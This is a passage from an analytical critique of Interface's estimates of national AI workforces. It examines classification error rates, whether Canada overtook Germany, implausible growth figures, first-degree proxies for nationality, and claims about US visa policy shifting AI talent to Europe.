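Interface acknowledges "noise at the individual level" and accepts that the model might label a borderline profile differently on a second run. But it argues that the errors largely disappear in the national figures, so it considers patterns by country and tier more reliable than individual labels.

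This is true when the errors cancel out, meaning the model wrongly removes as many people from a tier as it wrongly adds. Random errors cancel out when the two groups are the same size, but usually not when one is smaller, even if the model has no bias towards either answer. In a country with 100 tier 2 workers and 900 others, an error rate of 10 per cent in both directions removes 10 people from the tier and adds 90.

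For Germany, turning the formula around gives the true share:

true share = (measured share − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

With the hit rate fixed at 80 per cent, Germany's measured share of 14.5 per cent could reflect very different numbers of real specialists.

| False alarm rate | True tier 2 share | Tier 2 workers in Germany (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.0% | 18,800 |
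| 3.4% | 14.5% | 17,000 |
| 5% | 12.7% | 14,800 |
| 10% | 6.4% | 7,500 |

The published number is right if the false alarm rate is about 3.4 per cent. That rate is plausible, since most of the model's mistakes may be between tiers 0 and 1. At 10 per cent, more than half of the people counted as deep-learning specialists in Germany would be misclassified, and a researcher who read the model's written reasons should notice that fairly quickly. But nothing published rules out a rate of 5 or 6 per cent, which would reduce the German figure by thousands.

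If the hit rate and the false alarm rate are the same in every country, the ranking by tier 2 share remains correct, but the differences between countries look smaller than they are. With a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, a true share of 10 per cent appears as 17 per cent and a true share of 20 per cent appears as 24 per cent, so a country with twice another's share of specialists appears to have only 1.4 times its share.

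The ranking by number of tier 2 workers can still be wrong. Suppose one country has 100,000 AI workers, with 10 per cent in tier 2, and another has 60,000, with 20 per cent in tier 2. The smaller workforce has more specialists, 12,000 against 10,000. But the same errors would raise its count to 14,400 and the larger workforce's to 17,000, reversing the order. Countries with large workforces and a small share of specialists, most obviously India and the United States, gain the most from workers being wrongly placed in tier 2.

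The rates may also differ between countries, because profiles vary in length and language and job titles do not always translate well. The test cannot show whether they do, because 100 profiles spread evenly over 31 countries would include only about three from Germany.

Interface could resolve much of this by publishing a table comparing hand labels with model labels and using it to correct the national shares. It would first need to test more than 100 profiles. If the original 100 resembled the European average, only about 15 were in tier 2, and a hit rate estimated from 15 people has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

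### Does tier 0 belong in the count?

Interface's 2025 paper quotes the OECD's definition of the AI workforce: "workers possessing the skills necessary to develop and maintain AI systems". Tier 0 does not meet this definition because, as Interface describes it, the tier includes people with limited or no programming experience who use AI tools as end users.

One reason to count them anyway is that an AI company needs people who manage products and find customers. Interface suggests that the low American tier 2 share may reflect a mature industry that employs many such people. Employers outside the technology sector also look for basic AI knowledge. Pal and colleagues found that 29 per cent of AI-related job advertisements in 19 European countries asked for tier 0 skills, while only 22 per cent of the AI talent was in that tier. They conclude that AI literacy is in short supply.

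That conclusion treats tier 0 as a count of AI-literate people, and the number is far too low for that. Germany has nearly 25,000 people in the tier, but it must have millions who use AI tools and roughly understand what the tools do. Most of them have never listed AI as a skill on a networking site. Tier 0 counts only people who did, or whose profiles led Revelio Labs to predict that they had the skill, so it depends heavily on how people in each country present themselves.

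Tier 0 also collects mistakes from the previous step. The model has to label every profile 0, 1 or 2, with no option for people who don't belong in the pool. A translator or personal coach included by mistake would most likely end up in tier 0. Interface could not confirm 16 in 100 profiles as AI talent. If even half of those were errors, they could make up a large part of the tier, which contains about a fifth of the German pool.

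Tier 0 is worth reporting separately, but it does not belong in a total meant to show how many people a country has to build AI. Without it, Germany's total falls from 117,000 to about 92,000. Germany probably has more tier 0 workers than Canada, so leaving them out of both totals would widen Canada's lead.

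## Testing whether Canada really passed Germany

Canada probably has more AI workers than Germany, but the published figures don't show that it overtook Germany after April 2024. The size of the lead depends on how Interface turned profiles into national totals. The two snapshots behind the change in rank are hard to compare, and some of the growth rates between them are too high to be real.

### How large an error would reverse the order

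Canada's number of AI workers lies between Germany's 117,000 and the United Kingdom's 145,000. At the midpoint of that range, Canada would have 131,000, 12 per cent more than Germany.

Missing profiles could reverse the order, but how easily depends on whether the totals are plain counts of profiles or weighted estimates.

If the totals are plain counts and 80 per cent of Canada's AI workers have a public profile, a count of 131,000 means Canada has about 164,000 AI workers. Germany would have more than that if fewer than 71 per cent of its AI workers had a profile. Whatever Canada's coverage (the share of workers with a profile), Germany's would have to be only 11 per cent lower to reverse a lead in the middle of the range, and 19 per cent lower to reverse the largest possible lead. Among all workers, coverage is 81 per cent in Canada and 25 per cent in Germany, so a difference large enough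 to reverse the lead is very likely among AI workers.

If the totals are weighted, Germany has already received a large correction. Revelio Labs' general method assumes that a German is 0.31 times as likely as a Canadian in the same occupation to have a profile (25 divided by 81). Germany would be ahead only if the true ratio were even lower:

highest ratio at which Germany leads = 0.31 × German total / Canadian total

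The last two columns of the table show how low German coverage would have to be for Germany to be ahead, again assuming that 80 per cent of Canada's AI workers have a profile.

| Canada's published total | Lead over Germany | If plain counts | If weighted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 3,000 | below 78% | below 24% |
| 131,000 | 14,000 | below 71% | below 22% |
| 145,000 | 28,000 | below 65% | below 20% |

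AI workers are more likely than other people to have an online profile, so their coverage in Germany is probably well above 25 per cent. If the totals are weighted, Canada's lead is therefore fairly safe and may be larger than the ranking shows. For example, if half of Germany's AI workers had a profile, the ratio of German to Canadian AI workers would be only about half that in the published totals. But if the totals are unweighted counts, Germany is probably ahead.

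### Plain counts or weighted estimates?

With Desmarais's figures for the United States and India, the national totals add up to almost twice the 1.6 million people in the pool, which suggests that Interface weighted the totals. However, India's published share of the pool suggests that they are unweighted counts.

Interface writes that India accounts for over 16 per cent of the global AI workforce, and 16 per cent of 1.6 million is 256,000. The United States is only narrowly ahead, so it might have 270,000. These two estimates and the other countries' combined total of at least 1.1 million add up to about 1.6 million. If the 16 per cent refers to AI workers based in India, the Euronews article's totals for the United States and India are almost four times too high.

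But plain counts give a strange result for India. Bengaluru's 207,000 AI workers would make up about 80 per cent of the country's total, even though Interface also describes Hyderabad, Delhi and Pune as important technology centres. If India has nearly a million AI workers, Bengaluru's share is about a fifth, which is more believable.

If the figures were plain counts, the American one would be even stranger. Interface's 2024 data included 161 million American profiles and 11 million German ones, so about 1.7 in every 1,000 Americans with a profile would be AI workers, compared with 10.5 in every 1,000 Germans. A sixfold difference is very hard to believe when the United States has the largest AI workforce in the world, even though Germans on professional networks may be more technical than Americans because fewer Germans join.

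Weighted totals give more plausible numbers. If an American profile represents about 1.2 people and a German one 4.4, roughly 5 in 1,000 American profiles and 2.4 in 1,000 German profiles belong to AI workers. The German number seems a little low, which could mean the true German weight is below 4.4.

Weighting is the better explanation, so Canada's lead is probably real. The 16 per cent figure is still unexplained. It appears in a passage about where AI workers trained, so it may count people with Indian degrees rather than people working in India. It may also be India's share of profiles before weighting. Interface could settle the question by publishing the number of profiles behind each national total.

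### The comparison by tier

Germany ranks fourth in tier 2, so India or Canada must have fewer deep-learning specialists than Germany, although both have more AI workers in total. India would be behind only if fewer than 17,000 of its nearly one million AI workers, or less than 2 per cent, were in tier 2. Although India had the lowest tier 2 share in Interface's 2025 study, classification errors alone would probably put more than 2 per cent of Indian profiles in the tier.

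Canada could be behind Germany in tier 2 without such an extreme figure. Germany has 17,000 tier 2 specialists, so if Canada has 117,000 AI workers, it is behind whenever its tier 2 share is below 14.5 per cent. If it has 145,000, the threshold is 11.7 per cent. The American share was 10 per cent in 2025, and a similar share would give Canada between 12,000 and 14,500 specialists.

The result for tier 0 is less clear. Germany is fourth there too, with almost 25,000 people, and India has the most. The United States is far too large to be behind Germany, so either Canada or the United Kingdom probably is. The United Kingdom would be behind if less than 17 per cent of its pool were in tier 0, and Canada would be behind if its share were below a limit of between 17 and 21 per cent, depending on its total. Canada is more likely to be behind because its pool is smaller, but a modest difference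 in the mix of jobs could put the United Kingdom there instead.

Germany ranks fifth in tier 1, with 75,000 software developers and data specialists, which is consistent with Canada being ahead. If Canada has fewer people than Germany in the other two tiers, its lead in tier 1 must be larger than its lead in the total. For example, if Canada had 131,000 AI workers, with 13,000 in tier 2 and 24,000 in tier 0, it would have 94,000 in tier 1. It would then lead Germany by 19,000 in that tier but by only 14,000 overall.

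| | Germany | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| All AI workers | 117,000 | 117,000 to 145,000 |
| Tier 0 | almost 25,000 | probably fewer |
| Tier 1 | over 75,000 | almost certainly more |
| Tier 2 | over 17,000 | probably 12,000 to 14,500 |
| All AI workers per 1,000 inhabitants | 1.4 | 2.8 to 3.5 |
| Tier 1 per 1,000 inhabitants | 0.9 | over 1.8 |
| Tier 2 per 1,000 inhabitants | 0.2 | probably 0.3 to 0.35 |

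The Canadian tier 2 figures are based on the assumption that tier 2 workers make up a similar share of the talent pool in Canada and the United States. Canada has half as many people as Germany (about 41.5 million against 83 million), so it can have fewer specialists and still have more per person. It would fall behind Germany per person only if it had fewer than about 8,500 tier 2 workers, or 6 to 7 per cent of its pool.

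Counting AI workers per member of the labour force instead of per inhabitant hardly changes the result. Based on the labour force figures in Interface's 2024 paper, Germany has 2.6 per 1,000 and Canada has between 5.4 and 6.7. If the totals are weighted, Canada's lead in density is the most reliable part of the comparison, because German coverage would have to be extremely low to reverse it.

### Where the two countries stood in April 2024

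Canada passed Germany only if it was behind in the first snapshot. Interface's summary of the dpa report implies that Germany used to be fourth. Interface's 2024 paper charts national totals, but its text doesn't rank either country by total.

Other published figures make it hard to believe that Canada and Germany simply swapped places. Germany's reported growth in tier 2 implies that its whole AI talent pool had only about 57,000 people in April 2024, or at most 66,000 allowing for sampling error.

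If Germany was ahead of Canada in April 2024, Canada had fewer than 57,000 AI workers then and at least 117,000 in September 2025. Its pool would have more than doubled in seventeen months, while Germany's also doubled. No rich country's workforce in an established profession grows that fast. Either changes in the data account for much of the growth, or at least one of the published figures is wrong.

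France may also have been ahead of Germany in 2024. Interface reported then that France had more women in AI than any other EU country. Women made up about a quarter of France's AI workers, compared with 20.3 per cent in Germany. For France to have had more women, its AI workforce must have been at least 81 per cent as large as Germany's. In the new ranking, France has about 30,000 AI workers, or 26 per cent of Germany's total. That is a much larger change than Germany's fall of one place would suggest.

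Interface is also inconsistent about its baseline. The baseline in its methodology is the April 2024 snapshot from Revelio Labs, but its conclusion describes changes since "interface's July 2024 report". That report, by Hemmen and Pal, used LinkedIn data and a stricter definition of AI talent, so its figures do not belong in the same series. In Ireland, for example, people with Indian degrees made up 28 per cent of AI workers in the LinkedIn data but 21.9 per cent in the April 2024 baseline. The 2025 figure of 29.8 per cent is therefore an increase of about 8 percentage points from the April 2024 baseline, but only about 2 from the LinkedIn figure.

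### Growth rates that are too high

Science Business's *More tech workers are now moving from the US to Europe* gives the change in tier 2 for seven countries. These changes cover seventeen months, so the right-hand column converts each one to an annual rate with this formula:

annual growth factor = (growth factor over 17 months)^(12/17)

| Country | Reported change in tier 2 | Equivalent per year |
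|---|---|---|
| Italy | +117% | +73% |
| Netherlands | +87% | +56% |
| Germany | +65% | +42% |
| Spain | +38% | +26% |
| Sweden | +28% | +19% |
| Poland | −9% | −6% |
| France | −45% | −34% |

The increases are unusually large even as annual rates. Interface reports that the EU's AI workforce doubled between 2016 and 2023, or grew about 10 per cent a year. At that pace, Germany's 57,000 AI workers would have become about 66,000 by September 2025, not 117,000. Deep learning may well have grown faster than AI work in general, but the rates for Italy and the Netherlands are five to seven times the EU's earlier rate.

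The least plausible figure is France's loss of 45 per cent of its AI researchers and engineers in seventeen months. Catherine Schneider told Science Business that French companies are hiring less, and the article adds that some start-ups may have left for the United States. Interface also cites a 15.9 per cent fall in French visas for salaried workers in 2025. But weaker hiring and fewer visas only reduce the number of people joining the workforce. For the total to fall by 45 per cent, almost half of the existing researchers and engineers would have had to emigrate or change profession, even if nobody new had started. AI companies in Paris would have noticed departures on that scale.

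If a change in the data caused most of France's decline, it could also have caused much of Germany's increase. Science Business warns about the method but still presents Germany as having attracted thousands of new researchers, which is a much stronger claim than the data can support.

Revelio Labs' whole dataset also shrank by 6.5 per cent between the two snapshots, while the AI talent pool stayed at about 1.6 million. The share of AI workers among all profiles therefore rose from 0.24 to 0.26 per cent, a small shift for a period in which interest in AI grew so quickly. This is hard to reconcile with a doubling in Germany unless many AI workers disappeared from the data elsewhere.

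### Other figures that do not fit together

The density ranking changed more than Interface acknowledges. Interface calls the high densities of Ireland, Switzerland and Luxembourg consistent with its 2024 findings, but its 2024 paper ranked Luxembourg first in the EU for density and the Netherlands second, so Ireland was behind both. Ireland now has 4.19 AI workers per 1,000 inhabitants, Luxembourg 3.18 and the Netherlands 2.56. Unless the Dutch pool shrank, Ireland's density must have grown by at least 64 per cent. Luxembourg's density was also close behind Singapore's in 2024 and is now less than half as high.

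The city figures have similar problems. Interface ranks Bengaluru first in the world for AI talent per inhabitant, but it also places the densest concentration around Silicon Valley, with 23.86 AI workers per 1,000 inhabitants in San Francisco. Bengaluru has 207,000 AI workers, so it could beat San Francisco only if it had fewer than 8.7 million inhabitants. India's 2011 census counted about 8.4 million people in the city, and using that outdated figure would explain the ranking. The urban area now has roughly 14 million people, which gives Bengaluru about 15 AI workers per 1,000 inhabitants.

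In the 2024 paper, San Francisco had 11 AI workers per 1,000 inhabitants and nearby San Jose had almost 25. San Francisco's figure has since more than doubled. Interface may have merged the two areas, but that would raise the figure only to about 15, based on the 2024 numbers. Amsterdam was behind Seattle in 2024, so it had fewer than 10 AI workers per 1,000 inhabitants. In the new data it has 14 in tiers 1 and 2 alone.

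These city figures don't affect the national totals. But they suggest that the areas, populations or weights changed between the two papers, so a difference between an old chart and a new one may not be growth.

The figures on women show that even the April 2024 baseline is uncertain. In its 2024 paper, Interface put women's share of Germany's AI talent at 20.3 per cent. The new study gives these shares for the three tiers:

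| Germany | April 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Women in tier 0 | 30.4% | 28.9% |
| Women in tier 1 | 22.7% | 22.4% |
| Women in tier 2 | 21.4% | 19.3% |

An average of the three tiers for 2024 must be between 21.4 and 30.4 per cent, and 20.3 per cent is outside that range. With roughly today's mix of tiers, women's overall share in 2024 would have been about 24 per cent. A random sample of 1,000 profiles would rarely produce a gap that large from 20.3 per cent. Interface probably used weights in one calculation and not in the other, or recalculated the old snapshot.

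The workforce parity gap raises the same doubt. It widened by 4.1 percentage points, although women's share fell by no more than 2.1 points in any tier. The rest must come from a shift towards tiers with fewer women or from a higher share of women in the German workforce overall. Women's share of a national workforce usually changes by a few tenths of a point a year. If it rose by two points in this dataset, a change in which Germans have profiles is a more likely cause than a change in who has a job.

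### What could explain the change

At least five things could change a country's count between two snapshots. Because the profiles contain job histories, each would leave a different trace.

| Cause | Sign in the profiles |
|---|---|
| Hiring | Many people started their first AI job in the country after April 2024 |
| Migration | People's previous jobs were abroad, and the countries they left show a matching loss |
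| Relabelling | People have the same employer and start date as before, but a new job title or new AI skills |
| Revised data or weights | People already worked in the country in April 2024 but were missing from the first snapshot, or the same people now count for more |
| Sampling noise | Changes are small, go in both directions and disappear in a larger sample |

Sampling noise can explain only the smallest changes. If the model classified 1,000 profiles per country each time, a tier 2 count could rise or fall by around 20 per cent by chance. Poland's 9 per cent decline may therefore be due to chance, and Sweden's increase is only slightly larger than chance would produce. Germany's 65 per cent change is far outside that range.

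Migration isn't large enough either. Science Business reports that more tech workers now move from the United States to Europe than the other way, but only "by a very small margin". According to Interface, the share of the German pool with a first degree from a German university also rose, from 46 to 49.8 per cent. If the pool grew from 57,000 to 117,000, about 32,000 of the additional 60,000 people took their first degree in Germany. A few of them may have returned from abroad, but most cannot be immigrants.

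Relabelling, in which people add AI skills to their profiles without moving into deep learning, would explain why Germany's tier 2 grew in number but fell from 18 to 14.5 per cent of the German pool. The relabelled people would have entered tiers 0 and 1, reducing tier 2's share. But people add AI skills to their profiles all over the world, so relabelling should also have increased the global pool, which stayed the same size. It also cannot explain why the number of specialists in France nearly halved.

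Hiring surely contributed something, since Interface reports that the number of German AI start-ups grew by 36 per cent in 2025. But most start-ups are small, and new ones often recruit people who already worked in AI, which doesn't increase the national total.

Revised data or weights would explain most of the pattern, including the smaller dataset, the simultaneous jumps and collapses in neighbouring countries, and the new order of countries by density. New weights, or a new method for merging duplicate profiles or locating people, could raise one country's total and lower another's without anyone changing jobs. Germany's total is especially sensitive to the weights because each German profile probably counts as about four people. If the assumed coverage fell from 25 to 20 per cent, the total would rise by a quarter with the same profiles.

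Canada's total is less sensitive because its weights are close to 1. Revisions could have doubled it only if Revelio Labs had found many more Canadian profiles or Interface had identified many more of them as AI talent. A simpler explanation is that Canada was already ahead of Germany in April 2024, or that the older totals were weighted differently. Either would mean that the two countries did not really change places.

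Interface could test this with data it already has. The September 2025 profiles include past jobs with dates, so they can be used to reconstruct how many people worked in AI in each country in April 2024. The reported change then splits into two parts:

reported change = (2025 total − reconstructed 2024 total) + (reconstructed 2024 total − original 2024 total)

The first part is change in the labour market, because both numbers come from the same dataset with the same weights. The second part is revision. Suppose the reconstructed German total for April 2024 were 105,000. Only 12,000 of the apparent increase of 60,000 would then be real growth, and the other 48,000 would come from changes in the data. If the same calculation put Canada above 105,000 in April 2024, Canada would already have been ahead of Germany.

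The test would work best for people who qualify through a job title, who made up about 37 per cent of the pool in 2024. Skills on a profile usually have no date, so for everyone else Interface would have to match individual profiles across the two snapshots.

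## Tracing where AI workers were trained and where they move

About half of the AI workers in Germany earned their first degree at a German university, and their share has risen since April 2024. In most countries, the share of AI workers trained in India is also rising, while the share trained in China is falling. Interface links part of these changes to American visa rules and science cuts, which it thinks are pushing AI talent towards Europe. But its data end too early to show that, and the figures on Indian-trained workers are evidence against it.

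### The first degree as a stand-in for nationality

Online profiles rarely mention nationality, so Interface uses the country of a person's first degree instead. An engineer with a bachelor's degree from Delhi and a master's from Munich counts as Indian-trained, wherever she works now.

This usually works because most people start university in their home country. Only about 8 per cent of bachelor's students in OECD countries are international, according to OECD data that Interface cites, but the share varies a lot.

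| Country | International students among undergraduates |
|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | up to 28% |
| United Kingdom | 18% |
| Austria | 17% |
| United States | 4% |
| India | under 0.5% |

An Indian first degree is therefore a very good sign that someone is from India, while an Australian one is a much weaker sign that someone is from Australia. Many of Austria's foreign students are German. If one of them returns to work in Berlin, he counts as foreign-trained in his own country.

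The error is larger among people who work abroad, because international students are more likely than others to leave the country where they studied. Suppose 180 of 1,000 graduates of British universities came from other countries. If half of those 180 leave Britain after graduating, but only 5 per cent of the other 820 do, then 90 foreigners and 41 Britons work abroad with British degrees. Foreigners would make up more than two thirds of the people counted as British talent abroad.

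The measure also ignores later degrees. Interface reports that the number of Indian students in Germany rose by nearly 20 per cent, and many of them presumably came for a master's. If they stay and work in AI, they lower Germany's share of domestically trained workers, even though a German university taught them much of what they know about AI.

### How the shares changed

The table shows the published changes between April 2024 and September 2025. The last column gives the change relative to the starting share.

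| Trained in | Working in | 2024 | 2025 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Germany | 46.0% | 49.8% | +8% |
| Switzerland | Switzerland | 32.7% | 35.8% | +9% |
| Finland | Finland | 50.2% | 59.1% | +18% |
| Norway | Norway | 44.6% | 47.9% | +7% |
| India | United States | 15.6% | 19.0% | +22% |
| India | Ireland | 21.9% | 29.8% | +36% |
| India | United Arab Emirates | 28.2% | 33.4% | +18% |
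| India | EU | 7.7% | 8.3% | +8% |
| China | United States | 10.6% | 7.7% | −27% |
| China | France | 6.2% | 4.5% | −27% |
| China | Singapore | 15.3% | 10.8% | −29% |

These shares are more reliable than the national totals in one respect. If Revelio Labs gives all profiles from a country a higher weight, the country's total rises, but the share of its workers who trained in India stays the same.

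The share of Chinese-trained workers fell by almost the same proportion in the United States, France and Singapore, which is suspicious because their labour markets are very different. Interface attributes the decline to fears of espionage, limits on research funding and Beijing's efforts to bring scientists home. It also mentions the China Initiative, an American programme against economic espionage that drove many scientists of Chinese descent to leave, but that programme ended in 2022, two years before the first snapshot.

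The size of the American decline is also hard to explain through migration. If the United States has nearly a million AI workers and that total stayed the same, the number of Chinese-trained workers fell by about 29,000 in seventeen months. If none of them left, other workers must have raised the total by 38 per cent. Some Chinese researchers have certainly gone home, and more of the best now stay in China. But a change in how Revelio Labs recognises Chinese universities, or in how many Chinese-trained workers keep a public profile, would more easily produce the same drop on three continents.

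The Indian increases vary much more between countries, as real migration would. Ireland's increase is probably exaggerated, because its 2025 share is only slightly above LinkedIn's figure for 2024.

Interface says that India accounts for over 16 per cent of the global AI workforce, and links to an article about a study by the investment company Prosus and the consulting firm BCG, which counted professionals of Indian origin. The figure therefore appears to include Indians working abroad and does not come from Revelio's count of AI workers in India. This removes the main reason to think the national totals are plain counts of profiles, so Canada's lead over Germany is more likely to be real.

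### What a rising domestic share can mean

Interface concludes from the European figures that investment in AI education is producing more workers "within a short time frame", but a share can rise even if the number of graduates does not.

A hypothetical country has 1,000 AI workers, 460 trained there and 540 trained abroad. In an ordinary period, 92 domestic graduates and 108 foreign-trained workers join them, and the domestic share stays at 46 per cent. Any one of three changes would raise that share to 49.8 per cent, the German figure.

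| What happens | Trained at home | Trained abroad | Total | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary period | 552 | 648 | 1,200 | 46.0% |
| More graduates: 183 join instead of 92 | 643 | 648 | 1,291 | 49.8% |
| Fewer arrivals: 16 come instead of 108 | 552 | 556 | 1,108 | 49.8% |
| More departures: 92 foreign-trained workers leave | 552 | 556 | 1,108 | 49.8% |

More graduates would be good news for the country, while fewer arrivals or more departures would mean it had become less attractive. The total can show whether there were more graduates, but fewer arrivals and more departures have the same effect on the size of the workforce, so only data on individual moves can distinguish between the two.

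Germany's published totals imply that its AI workforce doubled, which is too fast to be real, so they are not reliable evidence of more graduates. Migration figures suggest the opposite of growth. BCG, which tracks the moves of highly skilled people between countries, reports that arrivals in Germany fell by 9 per cent in 2025 while departures rose by 3 per cent. These figures cover all highly skilled workers, so the pattern in AI may be different.

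New spending on education also takes years to affect the workforce. A German bachelor's degree usually takes at least three years, so most people who finished one in the summer of 2025 had enrolled by 2022. Earlier spending could have contributed, but hardly enough to explain the change in Finland's figures. If the number of foreign-trained workers there stayed the same, the number of Finnish-trained AI workers would have had to grow by 43 per cent in seventeen months.

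The measured share of Germany's AI workers who trained there could have risen because more Germans joined LinkedIn. Immigrants probably use the network more than locals, as it helps them find work in a country where they know few people. Suppose 600 of 1,000 AI workers in Germany trained there and 400 trained abroad, and that 40 per cent of the German-trained workers and 70 per cent of the foreign-trained workers have a profile. The data would then contain 240 German-trained and 280 foreign-trained workers, a domestic share of 46 per cent instead of the true 60. If the proportion of German-trained workers with a profile rose from 40 to 46 per cent, the measured share would rise to almost 50 per cent without any change in the workforce.

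### Did American policy send AI workers to Europe?

Interface is inconsistent about how strong its evidence is. In its summary, it writes that American policy "may be pushing" talent elsewhere, but in its introduction it writes that visa costs and student rules are "visibly reshaping" where AI talent goes. Euronews (2026) reported the effect as fact.

Most of the policies came too late to have much influence on data from September 2025.

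| Policy | Date | Possible effect on the September 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers | Announced on 19 September 2025 | None |
| Limit on how long foreign students can stay | Proposed in August 2025 | Only through expectations |
| Entry bans for citizens of certain countries | June 2025, expanded in December | Small, since India and China were not on the list |
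| Science cuts in the 2026 federal budget request | Published in May 2025 for the year from October | Mainly through expectations |

Some cuts took effect earlier, when the administration cancelled many existing research grants in the first half of 2025. Scientists who lost their funding could have left before September, but finding a job abroad, moving and updating a profile all take time.

Interface also reports that arrivals of Indian students in the United States fell by 46 per cent and arrivals of Chinese students by 26 per cent "in the last year". Its source is a Bloomberg article from August 2025 about a fourth consecutive monthly fall, so the figures probably compare single months. Students who stayed away that summer would not have been working in American AI by September even if they had come.

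Pal told Science Business that a change in mood can redirect people before any rule takes effect, and Schneider has spoken to tech workers who were asking for transfers from American to European offices. A change in mood had time to have some effect, because the seventeen months between the snapshots include the first eight months of the second Trump administration. Schneider's conversations show that some workers were thinking about leaving, but not how many left.

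Interface's own figures are a better test of whether American policy has already diverted many Indians to Europe. Indians are the largest group of foreign students in the United States and hold most H-1B visas. The Indian-trained share grew by 3.4 percentage points in the United States and by 0.6 in the EU. It should have grown faster in the EU if many Indians had already gone there instead.

Student figures from the same period also show that the supply of foreign graduates was still growing. The number of Indian students in the United States rose from 331,602 to 363,019 in the 2024–25 academic year, according to ThePrint's *17% drop in new international students in US in fall 2025* (2025). Many foreign graduates start their careers through Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets them work in the United States for up to three years after a technical degree. The number on OPT was 14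 per cent higher in autumn 2025 than a year earlier, according to the Institute of International Education's *Fall 2025 Snapshot on International Student Enrollment* (2025).

The best evidence for Interface's claim comes from BCG (2026), whose data run to the end of 2025. The United States attracted a larger share of the world's highly skilled migrants than the year before, including larger shares of technical workers and researchers with doctorates, but a smaller share of AI workers. The same visa rules apply to all these groups, so they can't easily explain why only the AI share fell. Better offers for AI specialists in other countries are at least as likely a reason. BCG concludes that, for highly skilled workers in general, American pay and opportunities still outweigh the effect of policy.

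BCG's results are not an independent check, since its tracker also uses data from Revelio Labs, as the Center for Global Development explains.

### More moves to Europe than to America

According to Interface, more AI workers now move from the United States to Europe than the other way, for the first time in the period it has studied. Interface does not say how many moved in either direction. The claim appears to come from Revelio Labs' *From Silicon Valley to the Seine* (2026), which reports the same reversal for tech workers in general. Many of them do not work in AI, and no published figures show that the reversal holds for those who do.

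Moves between Europe and the United States have declined in both directions since 2023, and the net flow reversed because moves to the United States fell more steeply. For example, if 1,000 tech workers a year moved from Europe to the United States and 800 moved the other way, Europe would lose 200. If those numbers fell to 600 and 620, Europe would gain 20, even though fewer people were arriving than before. The real gain is also very small, according to Science Business.

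The balance has favoured Europe since January 2025, according to Revelio figures in CBS News' *More Americans are quitting their U.S. jobs*. Donald Trump returned to office that month, but the two flows had been converging for some time. Revelio Labs names several causes, including weaker hiring in American tech after the pandemic, the growth of European tech centres, and visa rules, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

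The people who move are more likely to be mid-career or senior than other Americans who relocate to Europe. They earn less after moving, but in Spain, France and the Netherlands they typically rank higher among local earners than they did at home. Their experience could be valuable to Europe, even if too few of them move to change a national ranking.

### Six per cent of whom?

Interface also writes that the share of American workers who switched to a job abroad rose from just under 3 per cent in 2021 to nearly 6 per cent in 2025. Read literally, the 2025 figure would mean that about 10 million of the roughly 170 million people in the American labour force left the country.

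The original figure, in Revelio Labs' *US Talent Is Quietly Exiting* (2026), covers only people who changed jobs. About six of every 100 workers in the United States who changed jobs in 2025 took a job abroad. An earlier draft of Interface's study included the words "among those who switched jobs", but the published summary omits them.

Even the correct version is weak evidence about AI or about Americans. It covers every industry, from IT consulting, where nearly 16 per cent of job changers went abroad, to industries where only 3 per cent did. About 30 per cent of foreign-born job changers left, compared with under 1 per cent of those born in the United States. Since the overall rate was 6 per cent, more than four fifths of those who left must have been immigrants, many of them presumably going home.

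The rise also began in 2021, so policies from 2025 cannot have started it. Revelio Labs describes the rise as smooth and steady, and there is no jump in 2025 to suggest that those policies had a large additional effect. The strongest predictor of leaving was having a job that can be done entirely from home.

Revelio's estimate of how many workers left is hard to reconcile with the percentage. Ege Aksu, an economist at the company, told CBS News that about 2,000 to 2,500 workers a month left in 2025. If they were 6 per cent of job changers, only around 40,000 people a month would have changed jobs in the United States, but the real number is in the millions. Revelio may have counted only a small, well-documented group of profiles, in which case neither figure gives the true size of the outflow.

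### France's visas

France is the main exception to Interface's account of a more attractive Europe. Interface cites provisional government figures for 2025 as evidence of a French decline. Long-term talent visas fell by 7.9 per cent, mainly because visas for salaried workers fell by 15.9 per cent. Visas for special skills and talents, a category that includes scientists, rose by 1.4 per cent.

These visa figures cover salaried workers in all industries, but the study's introduction describes the fall as one in visas for "salaried tech workers". Interface made the same mistake in the draft's summary and corrected it in the final summary. The figures also leave out EU citizens, who need no visa to work in France. They are consistent with fewer foreign specialists arriving, but they can't show how many AI workers France gained or lost.

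Other analyses are more favourable to France. Revelio Labs found that France has a larger net gain of tech workers from the United States than any other European country, although arrivals have declined. BCG reports French gains in every category of talent in 2025, including AI. Interface's data suggest that France lost 45 per cent of its AI researchers and engineers, which is unlikely for a country that gained AI talent that year.

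### What has happened to American visas since

The H-1B fee is narrower than Interface's study describes, which says it also applies to extensions and amendments of existing visas. In October 2025, the immigration authorities limited it to new applications for people outside the United States, according to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics. The fee did not apply to foreign students who found jobs after graduating from American universities.

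Only 85 employers had paid the $100,000 H-1B fee by mid-February 2026, according to a government court filing cited in Best Law Firms' *Court Blocks $100K H-1B Fee*. The fee may still have had a considerable effect, because that count excludes employers who decided not to hire someone from abroad.

The courts have since disagreed about whether the fee is legal. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, but another in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax. An appeals court refused to suspend that ruling in July, Raymond (2026) reported for Reuters in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. President Trump extended the fee for another year in September, and a third judge blocked it again at the end of that month. By late November, the government had suspended the fee while the cases continued, according to AIP.

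In August, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a replacement fee of $103,265 for every application under the annual H-1B quota. It could affect many more people, because companies would have to pay it for most foreign graduates of American universities, whom the first fee did not cover. The proposal is not yet law, and AIP expects legal challenges.

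The number of foreign students is now clearly falling. The table compares the Institute of International Education's surveys from the last two autumns. The 2026 results are taken from Hollingsworth (2026), *Fewer students are traveling from abroad to study at US universities*.

| Change from the previous year | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All international students | −1% | −9% |
| New international students | −17% | −15% |
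| Graduates working through OPT | +14% | −6% |

Over the two falls together, the number of new students has dropped by about 29 per cent since 2024. Of the more than 800 institutions in the latest survey, 88 per cent blamed the visa application process and 70 per cent blamed travel restrictions. These are the views of university administrators, not of the students who stayed away, but they fit the timing well.

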